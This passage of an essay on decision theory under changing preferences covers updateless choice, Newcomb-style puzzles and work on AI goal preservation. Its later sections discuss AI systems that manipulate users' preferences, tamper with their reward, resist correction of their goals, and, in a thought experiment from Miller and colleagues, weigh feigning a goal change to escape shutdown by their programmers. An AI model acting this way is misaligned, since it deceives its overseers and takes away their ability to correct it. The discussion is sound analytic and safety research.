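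He also argues that Rosa needn't consider how her later self will set the weights, just as someone deciding for a group may favour the people closest to them without asking how the others would have weighted everyone. This defends each of Rosa's choices separately, but it doesn't help her carry out a plan that depends on both.

### When someone else can change what you want

A person's changing preferences also create a problem for anyone trying to help that person. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim for when its actions can change what its user wants. Developers usually train such systems to maximise a reward function, which scores what the system does, and assume that the user's preferences stay the same.

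In Carroll and colleagues' model, each step has a state of the world and a state of the user's mind, and the AI's action can affect both. Every state of mind has its own reward function, so the same action can score differently under different reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under all the reward functions the user might come to have.

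A simple example is an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at 100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If it uses only the original Bob's scores, it should show him none.

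Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores the user's earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the user miserable later |
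| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have given without the AI | Can still push the user in bad directions, and gives up on helping their preferences improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the AI mustn't alter how their preferences develop | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
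| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the user might have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction |

All eight either lead to undesirable influence in some cases or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Even the initial user's scores can give the AI a reason to change the user. In an example based on Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and would keep encouraging him after he had come to hate it.

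These are small, invented examples, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the AI knows how its actions will affect the user's preferences and has some clear way of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues seem right to argue that the first assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even when the AI knows these effects.

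They also think some existing systems have objectives like those on the list. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is close to final reward, which could help explain why such models flatter their users. An average like Pettigrew's would have a similar weakness as an objective for an AI. If the later user's preferences had any weight, the AI could raise the average by making that user easier to please.

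## Updateless policies when values change

If Rosa averages over her selves but favours whichever one is choosing, she will want a contract to hold her to her plan. She wouldn't need one if she chose a policy in advance, a rule that specifies what to do in every situation she may meet, and then simply followed it. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, defines rational choice this way. An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before certain information arrived, even after it has arrived. Dai designed the theory for agents who learn things, not for agents whose wants change, so it isn't obvious what it implies for Rosa.

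### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, you see two transparent boxes and may take one or both. The small box holds $1,000, and the big box holds either $10,000 or nothing. A very accurate predictor put $10,000 in the big box if and only if it predicted that you would take only the big box, whether you saw that it was full or empty.

Suppose you see that the big box is empty. An agent that updates on this takes the small box, because it will get $1,000 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. An updateless agent leaves the small box and gets nothing. It knows the big box is empty, but it compares whole policies using the probabilities it had before it looked.

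| Policy | Big box, if the predictor is right | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the small box | full | $10,000 |
| Always take it | empty | $1,000 |
| Take it only if the big box is empty | empty | $1,000 |
| Take it only if the big box is full | empty | $0 |

The last policy might appeal to someone who wants to prove the predictor wrong, but it fails even at that. The predictor left the big box empty because it correctly predicted that this person would take the small box if the big one were full.

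If the predictor never errs, an agent with the best policy never sees an empty big box. If it errs one time in ten, an agent that never takes the small box averages $9,000, and one that always takes it averages 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 11,000 = $2,000. When the predictor misjudges the first agent, that agent leaves behind $1,000 it can see, but its policy still has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

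Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give the rule as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E_p(u \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi).$$

Here *π* is a policy, *p* is the agent's original probabilities and *u* is its utility function. In Dai's first version, the agent chose one action at a time instead of a whole policy, which can go wrong when it has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability *q* to choosing red on the other occasion, red is worth 5*q* and green 10(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is above two thirds. An agent that chose the whole policy at once would press green both times.

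The formula contains a single, fixed *u*. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that its success depends only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. Under that condition, any policy in which the agent rewrites itself has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. But the proof doesn't cover an agent whose *u* will change.

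For Rosa, the result depends on which utilities *u* stands for in the formula. With today's utilities, the best policy is to leave and then return, whatever she wants by then. This policy is worth 6, and following it is the same as resolute choice. If she instead chooses when the time comes, using her earlier beliefs but her new utilities, settling abroad is worth 7 and returning is worth 5, so she settles. Refusing to update her beliefs therefore does not by itself protect her plan from a change in her preferences.

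### A creature whose goals change at midnight

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks most of what people call updatelessness is really consistency of preference. He imagines a creature that pursues its goals rationally on any given day but gets new goals every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday joy and happiness. On Monday it would like to prevent the change, and should plan with it in mind. But on Tuesday it isn't making a mistake by working for joy, and it has no special reason to go back to Monday's projects. Christiano thinks it's a matter of wording whether we call the creature one agent or a series of agents.

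The creatures of different days could still gain by cooperating. They can't bargain in the ordinary way, because Monday's creature can affect Tuesday's but Tuesday's can't affect Monday's. But Tuesday's creature might believe that it decides much as Monday's did. If it is kind to Wednesday's creature, that suggests that Monday's was kind to it. Or it might believe that Monday's creature predicted its behaviour and helped it only because Monday's creature expected something in return, which gives Tuesday's creature a reason to reciprocate.

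One reader objected that neither argument would persuade an agent that updates in the usual way, because by Tuesday it can see how helpful its Monday self was. Christiano agreed. This cooperation works only for agents that are already updateless, or that suspect they exist only in someone else's prediction. The cooperating agents don't have to be the same creature on different days, since two strangers who could predict each other would have the same reasons to cooperate.

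He then argues that people resemble the creature more than they think. Suppose that at 7am there is an even chance that a bell will ring at 8, and that one of two possible Pauls has to stub his toe, either the one who hears the bell or the one who doesn't. At 7am, Paul doesn't mind which. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the Paul who didn't hear it.

Christiano changes the story to answer the objection that Paul always cared about himself and has only learned which possibility is real. At 7am someone duplicates Paul and sends the copies to different cities, and the bell will ring in only one city. Before the copying, Paul knows that there will be two of him and cares about both. After the bell, each copy cares mainly about itself, although both are real and both know it. Christiano doubts that there is any fact about which copy is "the real me", so he is not persuaded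 by the reply that Paul cared about that copy all along and didn't know which it would be. He also thinks it makes little difference whether we say that Paul's preferences have changed or that "the real me" now refers to someone else.

On this view, the values of the person in front of the empty box have also changed. Earlier, they cared about every version of themselves that might stand there, in proportion to its probability. When they see the empty box, they stop caring about the versions that see a full one, so they take the $1,000. This change came from information rather than the passage of time, so unlike the midnight creature, they could have prevented it by closing their eyes.

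It is hard to tell the two descriptions apart from the person's choices, because in an expected utility calculation, setting the probability of the full box to zero has the same effect on every choice as no longer caring what happens if it is full. The ordinary description seems more natural for the boxes, since the person still wants money as much as before. The story of the copies supports Christiano's description better, because the bell doesn't rule out the existence of any copy. If his description is right, the bell changes the hearer's values, just as the letter ended a sociable person's taste for company.

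Another reader pointed out that leaving the small box doesn't benefit a version of you that sees a full one. That version has its $10,000 in any case, and your policy only makes it more likely that such a version exists. So the person at the empty box would have to care about which possible selves become real, and many people who care about their own future don't.

Altruism can give you a reason to leave the small box even when you see that the other box is empty. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of you, and you would give any winnings to a good cause. You might think you could be the simulation, in which case leaving the small box would give $10,000 to a real person who would spend it as you would. A selfish person has no such reason, because that real person is someone else. But another reader noted that even an altruist needs to know what the simulation is for. If its purpose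 were to fill a box only for people who take the $1,000, leaving the money would do harm.

### Whether to stop the change

If seeing the box changes whom a person cares about, their earlier self might want to prevent that. Dai asked Christiano whether Paul, before the copying, should alter his brain so that both copies would keep caring about each other. Dai had raised the puzzle earlier in *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Such an agent would want to freeze its current values. A human might instead think the narrowing was a mistake and try to reverse it. Someone who restored the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai didn't know whether people should freeze their values, reverse the narrowing,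 or do neither.

Christiano would resolve to keep caring about his copies, but he wouldn't try to undo changes that have already happened. He also doesn't think you should always pay to keep your preferences fixed. But he is confident that if chance will turn your preferences into either A or B, you should pay to have them become a suitable mixture of the two instead. In the box problem, your present values are already such a mixture because you care about everyone you might become, so keeping those values is the same as adopting the mixture.

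One commenter thought this overstated what the selves gain. Future selves who closely resemble each other could make many of the mutually beneficial trades anyway, by recognising that they decide alike. On this view, freezing your values adds control over which selves come to exist, and one-way transfers from selves who are well placed to help to selves who are well placed to be helped. Some of your future selves will predictably lose by this, and you decide how to weigh their losses against the others' gains. The commenter still thought freezing your values was a good thing to do.

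A sharper objection was that if the later selves are different agents, fixing their values in advance looks like brainwashing someone into agreeing with you. We don't think it's altruistic to deny people birth control to save them from sin, because that isn't what they want. The objector also thought that agents who respect each other's preferences by default will find it easier to cooperate. Christiano largely accepted this. He thinks the creature should respect the values of its predecessors and successors much as it respects other agents' values, though he is unsure how far this extends to successors who may never exist. He is inclined to be generous about how human values have drifted over past millennia and more cautious about new kinds of change.

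Rosa can't use his argument for the mixture. Her values won't turn into A or B by chance; if she goes, they'll probably shift towards independence. Her present preference for living near her family also isn't a compromise among the people she might become, so freezing it would favour one side of the conflict.

### Choosing a policy without knowing what you value

The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows what it wants when it chooses its policy. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned this assumption. In the version of the theory he considers, an agent facing a decision returns to an earlier state of belief, briefly searches for the policy that best serves its utility function according to those beliefs, and then applies that policy to what it knows now. During the search, it sets aside what it has since learned about the world but keeps its present utility function. Ngo finds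 this suspicious because an agent that goes back far enough no longer knows who or where it is, and it's hard to see how it could still know what it cares about.

Ngo's first proposal is to let the policy take the utility function as an input. The earlier agent would choose a rule of the form "if you know this and want that, do this". To pick the best rule, it has to serve all the utility functions it might come to have. That means adding up the utilities of different agents, and Ngo notes that there is no standard way to do so. Putting Rosa's present and later selves on one scale raises the same difficulty, but the earlier agent may face thousands of possible selves.

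Ngo next suggested that the earlier agent should look for the policy and the value-learning procedure that do best together. The procedure would turn any later state of belief into a utility function on a common scale. He soon withdrew this idea. He didn't say why, but one flaw is that it has no independent standard for judging the procedure. A procedure that assigned maximum utility to every outcome would get a perfect score with any policy.

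Ngo's final proposal is for the agent to go back to its earlier preferences as well as its earlier beliefs. These include preferences about how its values should develop, and the agent picks the policy and learning procedure that best serve those preferences. The earlier agent could then tell the present one to change what it wants. Ngo admits this sounds odd, but he doubts it's any odder than being told what to do, and everyone got their values from some process. He thinks the proposal makes the theory partly an ethical one.

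For Rosa, this makes the choice of policy depend entirely on what she thinks today about her own development. If she approves of people changing through long experience of a place, her policy should be to go and let her later self decide. If she thinks such changes wear away what matters to her, it should be to come home. This is close to deciding by her preferences about her own preferences, and those can change abroad too. She also has to choose which date to judge the policy from, since at fifteen she may have had quite different views on how a person should develop.

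One reply to Ngo was that an agent can treat its current utility function as another observation. The ordinary theory then applies without change, since a policy already specifies what to do after each observation. Ngo answered that nobody observes their own utility function directly, so some procedure has to derive it from experience, and the dispute is about which procedure to choose. His critic accepted the point and added that a procedure fixed at the start suits values that are already rigid better than values people build up as they go along.

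The other reply was that Ngo had misread the purpose of returning to an earlier state of belief. Updating makes an agent stop caring about possibilities it has ruled out, and going back preserves what it cared about before. On this view, a current utility function that differs from the earlier one is an error and should have no influence. This is probably the more faithful reading of the original theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai writes that the theory only "solves" the problem of values that depend on who or where one is by assuming that the agent has no such values, although people seem to have them. But when a person's values have changed, calling the new ones an error decides by definition which values should count.

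### The paperclip maker and the lollipop maker

Ngo's critic also worried that an agent unsure of its values could be persuaded to give everything to whichever possible version of itself is easiest to please. Ngo replied with a case in which handing everything over looks reasonable. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only lollipops. In one possible world paperclips are easy to make and lollipops are hard, and in the other it's the reverse. The lollipop maker says that, before it knew which world they were in, it committed to handing over all its resources if paperclips turned out to be easy to make, as long as the paperclip maker would do the same if lollipops were easy. Lollipops turned out to be easy, so it asks for the paperclip maker's resources.

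Suppose the two worlds are equally likely and each agent has one unit of resources, which yields 100 units of the easy good or 10 units of the hard one.

| Paperclips made | Paperclips are easy | Lollipops are easy | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps its own unit | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Both keep the pact | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The table for lollipops is the mirror image. Each agent raises its expectation from 55 to 100 by its own standard, so nobody has to decide how many lollipops a paperclip is worth. But in the actual world, the paperclip maker gives up ten certain paperclips and gets none in return, which an updateless agent will do and an agent that updates will not.

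The result depends on the original probabilities. If *q* is the probability that paperclips are easy, the pact gives the paperclip maker 200*q* instead of 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which is more only if *q* is above 1/11. The lollipop maker gains only if *q* is below 10/11. A paperclip maker that had always thought lollipops almost certain to be the easy good would have no reason to follow the pact.

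The example has two agents, both of which exist in either world. To apply it to changing values, imagine one agent with one unit of resources that is equally likely to end up wanting either good, whichever world it is in. If it always makes what it turns out to want, it can expect to make 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 27.5 paperclips and as many lollipops. If it always makes whatever is easy, it can expect to make 50 of each. The second policy is better whether judged by paperclips or by lollipops, which is why Christiano advises becoming a mixture.

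But this counts paperclips made by a self that wanted lollipops. If we count only goods that the self that exists wants, making what it wants yields 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, and making what is easy yields 0.5 × 100 = 50. The compromise is then worse, so it is worth making only if each possible self cares about what happens in cases where it never exists. Pettigrew's average leaves out selves that don't exist, and someone who agrees with him about that should be wary of the pact.

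Ngo doesn't think an agent should accept every such deal. It would be crazy to give all your resources to a creature that wanted to maximise pain just because it pointed out that pain is easier to produce than pleasure. But he gives no rule for telling good deals from bad ones. His critic argued that an agent that simply maximises expected value takes every bet its beliefs favour, and that adjusting its beliefs to avoid the bad bets only shifts the problem to how it chooses its beliefs.

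### Whose standpoint counts

The paperclip maker might protest that it never agreed to anything and now knows which world it is in. Anthony DiGiovanni defends that kind of protest, drawing on Hedden's comparison of a later self to another person. Your selves before and after seeing the boxes have different evidence, and neither has a privileged view. If the earlier self can really bind the later one, it should, and then you don't need an updateless theory to explain why the later self leaves the small box. But intending to leave the box doesn't bind the later self, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

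A defender can say that the later self is choosing a policy, and that leaving the small box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that it makes the most money only according to the probabilities of someone who hasn't yet seen the boxes. The later self has seen them, so insisting on those probabilities assumes what the defender set out to prove. Everyday resolutions don't support the defender's view either. Someone who meant to go to the gym has usually built up some momentum by the time they get there, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it, but it's hard to imagine feeling bad about taking $1,000 from an open box.

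DiGiovanni also discusses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's question about Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller whom a driver will rescue only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching the city. In the desert, the traveller would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off their own arm if they didn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why they shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. To DiGiovanni, this is like asking why the traveller's mother, who wants the traveller to live as much as the traveller does, shouldn't burn $5 because the frail and harmless driver demands it once the traveller is safe. The comparison is fair only if the driver's decision to rescue the traveller depended on predicting what the mother would do, and in that case a defender of updateless choice will probably think she should burn the money.

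DiGiovanni grants that it can be sensible to convince yourself of updatelessness beforehand, because you may then get the $10,000. He thinks people extend this reasoning too far, to two kinds of cases. In the first, no earlier self was ever in a position to want the commitment. A paperclip maker built after everyone knew that lollipops were easy would be an example. In the second, people formed an intention but could still have done otherwise, so they never had the commitment they thought they were benefiting from. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations but treats them as cooperation with your past self, a consideration outside decision theory. That makes them easier to accept, but anyone who feels no loyalty to their past self can then reject them without being irrational.

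His objection is stronger against Rosa's plan than against leaving the small box. An agent facing the boxes still wants money, as its earlier self did, so it can at least see that the policy serves an aim they share. Once Rosa is abroad, she has different information and different aims, and neither gives her a reason to follow the policy of returning.

### Old mistakes and early commitments

An agent that judges every policy by its original beliefs also keeps any mistakes in them. If it was badly wrong at the start, it may follow a foolish strategy forever. Updateless agents can still respond to what they see, because a policy can depend on observations, as "take an umbrella if it's raining" does. In most situations, the best policy leads to the same acts as ordinary updating.

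An updateless agent learns from evidence except where its behaviour in other cases affects what it gets, as an example from Demski and colleagues shows. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. With a fair coin, being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. Now suppose you don't know the coin's bias, all biases are equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor asks what you would have done after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to use them and pay only if the probability of heads seems to be below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over everything you might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the practice tosses and pay regardless.

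This works because the agent starts with sensible probabilities. Demski and colleagues concede that a realistic agent, which hasn't had time to think through what its beliefs imply, starts with "terrible" ones. For example, its first opinions about mathematics could be almost anything. The researchers haven't yet found a satisfactory way for such an agent to be updateless without being stuck with those first opinions.

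The same problem arises with values. Few people would want their ten-year-old self to have fixed their values for life, partly because they have learned things since. Dai has pointed out how hard it is to stop the regress to earlier selves. If you decide today to bind yourself to your present outlook, you might reflect that you would have done the same at fifteen if you had happened to know about the idea. It's unclear why you shouldn't now act as if you had made that earlier commitment.

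Agents may also feel pressure to commit before they have thought things through. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, use the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice's payoff is 0 if only her opponent swerves, -1 if she swerves and -10 if they crash. Her opponent can predict her, and she expects the opponent to swerve if she will go straight whatever happens. So she commits to going straight, without having considered that some opponents are crazy and never swerve. This occurs to her only when she sees her opponent coming straight at her.

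A closed-minded Alice keeps her commitment. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she would have given to crazy opponents at the outset, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If her answer is *c*, she loses 10*c* on average by going straight and 1 by swerving when the opponent doesn't, so she should swerve if *c* is above 0.1. At *c* = 0.5, she would lose 5 on average by keeping the old commitment.

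Open-mindedness can also expose Alice to exploitation. A sane opponent who can predict that Alice will reconsider has a reason to drive straight at her, because doing so makes her think of crazy opponents. She then loses 1, where a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always both follow the policy that looks best in hindsight and avoid this kind of exploitation, and they prefer to follow the policy. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice gives up nothing when judged by the probabilities she now thinks she should have started with, and that an agent who knows it may have overlooked something has good reason to defer to a later self who has noticed it.

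That seems right about crazy drivers, because Alice had failed to consider them. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be equally open-minded about their values. If so, Rosa would have to ask what she should have wanted before she left. After two years abroad, she may well answer that she should have wanted independence all along, and stay.

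## Whether a rational agent must protect its goals

Suppose Rosa could take a pill before leaving that would stop her preferences from changing. By her present utilities she should take it, because she could then leave and rely on herself to come home. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly every sufficiently intelligent system has a similar reason to guard its utility function. The argument has the following premises:

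1. The agent picks the option that scores highest by the utility function it has when it chooses.
2. That function covers what happens after a possible change of goal.
3. What happens then will depend partly on what the agent does then.
4. The agent will then act on whatever utility function it has at that point.
5. An agent acting on a different function will usually do less for the present one.
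6. The agent can foresee all this.

When an agent uses its present utility function to decide whether to change that function, keeping it usually scores higher. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Before it switches, it still judges both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and the old goal would probably lead to more.

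The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as surviving, acquiring resources and keeping their goals intact. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. If he is right, an AI with a badly chosen goal will have a reason to stop people from correcting that goal.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action does something in the world and also selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agents differ in what they try to maximise:

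$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & E_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *t* is the present step, *h<sub>k</sub>* is everything that has happened up to step *k*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later steps. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have by then, *u*<sub>k+1</sub>, while the other two use their present one, *u<sub>t</sub>*. *E*<sub>same</sub> is the expectation if the agent keeps following its present policy however it modifies itself. *E*<sub>real</sub> is the expectation given that a changed agent will behave differently.

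Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose it wins 80% of its games when it tries to win, and would win 10% if it stopped caring about winning.

| Agent | Value of the next game if it keeps its goal | Value if it rewrites its goal | What it does |
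|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove each of these results in general. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than switching to a utility function that is always satisfied. At worst, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving maximum utility, and might be hard to stop. An ignorant agent sees no difference between rewrites, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by that function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches.

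These agents resemble people from earlier sections. The ignorant agent is a naive chooser, and the realistic agent is a sophisticated one. The hedonistic agent counts only whether it gets what it wants at the time, which is the rule by which Aneri should join the police. The chess program is the extreme case of this rule, because it can choose a desire that nothing could frustrate.

The realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as to run faster, and its designers don't have to penalise rewriting. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do. It also covers only the utility function, not the information fed into it, so the agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

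If the designers specified the wrong utility function, the same theorem implies that the agent will resist their attempts to replace it. The agent will also resist if they planned to replace its function in stages as it learned more about what they wanted, because stopping the learning scores better under its first function. Dewey's sandwich drone avoids this problem because its single fixed function already accounts for what it learns about its destination. Researchers have proposed other designs to remove the resistance.

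Omohundro's conclusion holds for agents that judge the future by their present utility function and foresee how changing it would affect their behaviour. This is almost true by definition, as Everitt and colleagues nearly admit. It leaves open whether a rational agent must judge the future that way.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent doesn't have to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis appeals only to means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply whatever the agent's ends are. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

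Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she'll lose interest overnight unless she presses a button today. She paints all day and doesn't press it. She'll stop painting tomorrow, but that won't be a mistake, because she'll no longer want a blue wall. Christiano's creature likewise makes no mistake when it wakes with new goals and pursues them. There seems to be no moment at which Marian has the goal and neglects it.

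The obvious reply is that Marian neglects a necessary means to her goal today, when she chooses not to press the button. She still wants the wall blue, and she knows that it won't get painted if she loses interest. Southan and colleagues answer that this case is special because the means is the goal itself. By the time the wall is left unfinished, Marian no longer has the goal of finishing it, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

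This answer seems to prove too much. Suppose a man wants his children to have his house when he dies, but he never writes a will. The children lose the house only after his death, when he no longer has any goals, so he too never fails at a goal while he has it. Yet while he was alive, he clearly neglected a means to something he wanted. This suggests that a person can be irrational about means even if they are dead or no longer care when the plan fails, and if that is right, Marian is irrational today.

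The argument is stronger for goals that don't extend past the change. If a paperclip maker cares only about how many paperclips its next action produces, it has no reason to prefer either of two actions that would each produce ten, even if one would also turn it into a maker of cakes. Similarly, Marian might want a blue wall only for as long as she goes on wanting one, as people want a snack only while they're hungry. Her current preferences would then give her no reason to avoid losing interest. These agents don't satisfy the second premise of Omohundro's argument. Since nobody knows what a superintelligent AI would want, this is a significant limit on a thesis that was meant to cover almost any goal. But much of what people would like AI systems to do, such as running a company or curing a disease, takes a long time and matters after the next action.

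Southan and colleagues are also making a claim about what rationality forbids. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. Even if they are right that rationality permits Marian to skip the button, a machine that always takes the option with the highest score by its present function will press it, because pressing scores higher. If they are wrong, a real system could still lose its goals through a fault or further training, just as people drop projects that it would have been rational for them to keep. Predicting what an AI will do requires knowing how it evaluates its options, and an account of rationality doesn't settle that.

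### If the goals were random

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we should expect of a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we know nothing about its desires and treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. In such a draw, no outcome is more desirable on average than any other, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another.

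In a simple case, an agent, Sia, cares only about whether it ends up with A or B. It first decides whether to keep its desires or change them, and then picks A or B. If it changes them, it will pick B. Half of all possible versions of Sia prefer A and so want to keep their desires. The other half prefer B and will get it either way, so they don't mind, and no version has a reason to change.

Sia might also care about whether its desires change. It could then bring about three outcomes: keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, or changing them and getting B. If Sia's values for these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that Sia does best by keeping its desires is two in three. With ten options at the second stage, the probability rises to ten in eleven. This is because an agent that keeps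 its desires can still choose whichever later option it now likes best, while one that changes them has to accept whatever its successor picks.

Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half in this sort of decision, and that the same mechanism should operate in many others. It doesn't operate in every decision. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left button as often as possible, but pressing it makes Sia want to press only the right button, and pressing the right button makes Sia want to press only the left. If Sia has ten presses and starts on the left, it will alternate and press the left button five times. Avoiding the left button would protect Sia's goal, but Sia would then never press it.

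It is unclear how often cases like this come up, because there is no obvious way to average over all the decisions an agent could face. The desires of real AI systems also aren't drawn at random, since developers train them for particular purposes. Gallow grants the assumption of randomness for the sake of argument, and concludes that the bias towards keeping one's desires gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would by default bring catastrophe. That seems fair, because an agent can be more likely than not to keep its desires and still have no reason to harm anyone.

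### When changing a goal serves it

An agent can also serve a goal by changing it when other agents respond to what it wants, which is a less contrived case than Sia's two buttons. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible to anyone. An enemy will attack unless this country would retaliate. But retaliating after an attack would only kill more people, so the country wouldn't do it, and the enemy knows that.

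As in Kavka's toxin puzzle, the country benefits from forming an intention that it won't benefit from carrying out, in this case to retaliate if attacked. Gauthier again holds that one should carry out the intention. MacIntosh wants to keep the ordinary rule that a rational choice maximises the preferences one has when choosing, and so argues that the country should change its preferences to want retaliation for its own sake after an attack. Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation does another 100. If the country keeps its original preferences, it will be attacked and won't retaliate, so it can expect 100 units of harm. If the new preferences reduce the probability of an attack to *p*, it can expect 200*p*, so by its original preferences it should change whenever *p* is below one half. If the attack comes anyway, the country will most want to retaliate, so the ordinary rule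 will tell it to do so.

MacIntosh argues that the country has no reason to drop its new preference when deterrence fails, even though the preference has then lost its purpose. The country acquired the preference as a means of deterrence, but it now prefers retaliation as an end and no longer ranks minimising harm first. Because it has made itself want to retaliate, it would not have to do so unwillingly, as a resolute chooser would.

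The preference also needs careful wording. Suppose no threat could have stopped the enemy's attack. A country that simply wanted to retaliate would still do so, for nothing. MacIntosh therefore recommends a preference for retaliating only against attackers whom the prospect of retaliation could have deterred. Even then, a country that began by wanting to minimise harm may end up killing millions of people without regret. MacIntosh would say that it made the best choice available at each point. Someone who finds the result monstrous may decide that one shouldn't acquire certain preferences, however useful they are, but that is a moral objection and falls outside the theory of instrumental rationality.

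Omohundro had already allowed for this kind of case and for two others: an agent may care what form its utility function takes, or storing it may take too many resources. Miller and colleagues develop the strategic case as it applies to AI. They give three conditions that will probably hold in most cases where an AI wants to change its utility function: the AI expects the change to serve its current function better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its function.

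In one thought experiment, programmers build an AI that cares only about paperclips, become frightened of it and consider switching it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but it sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Suppose the AI would make 1,000 paperclips if left running with its old goal, and 500 with the new one. If the programmers would certainly switch off an AI with the old goal, the AI can expect 500 paperclips if it rewrites its goal and none if it refuses.

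The AI might do better by only pretending to change. If it can fool the programmers with probability *q*, pretending is worth 1,000*q*, so it should honestly change only if *q* is below one half. The AI in the story thinks it would probably get caught. Later it becomes powerful enough to turn everybody into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It searches its own code for any hidden mechanism its earlier self planted to restore the old goal.

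An agent can get the benefit of adopting a new utility function by keeping its old one and behaving as if it had changed, provided others respond only to its behaviour. This fails if they can inspect the function, or if they know that the good behaviour will stop when they lose their power over the agent. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone else to have no strategic reason to change its function. One that must worry about a few powerful neighbours would probably change somewhat, and one competing for survival with many equals might give up almost its entire original goal.

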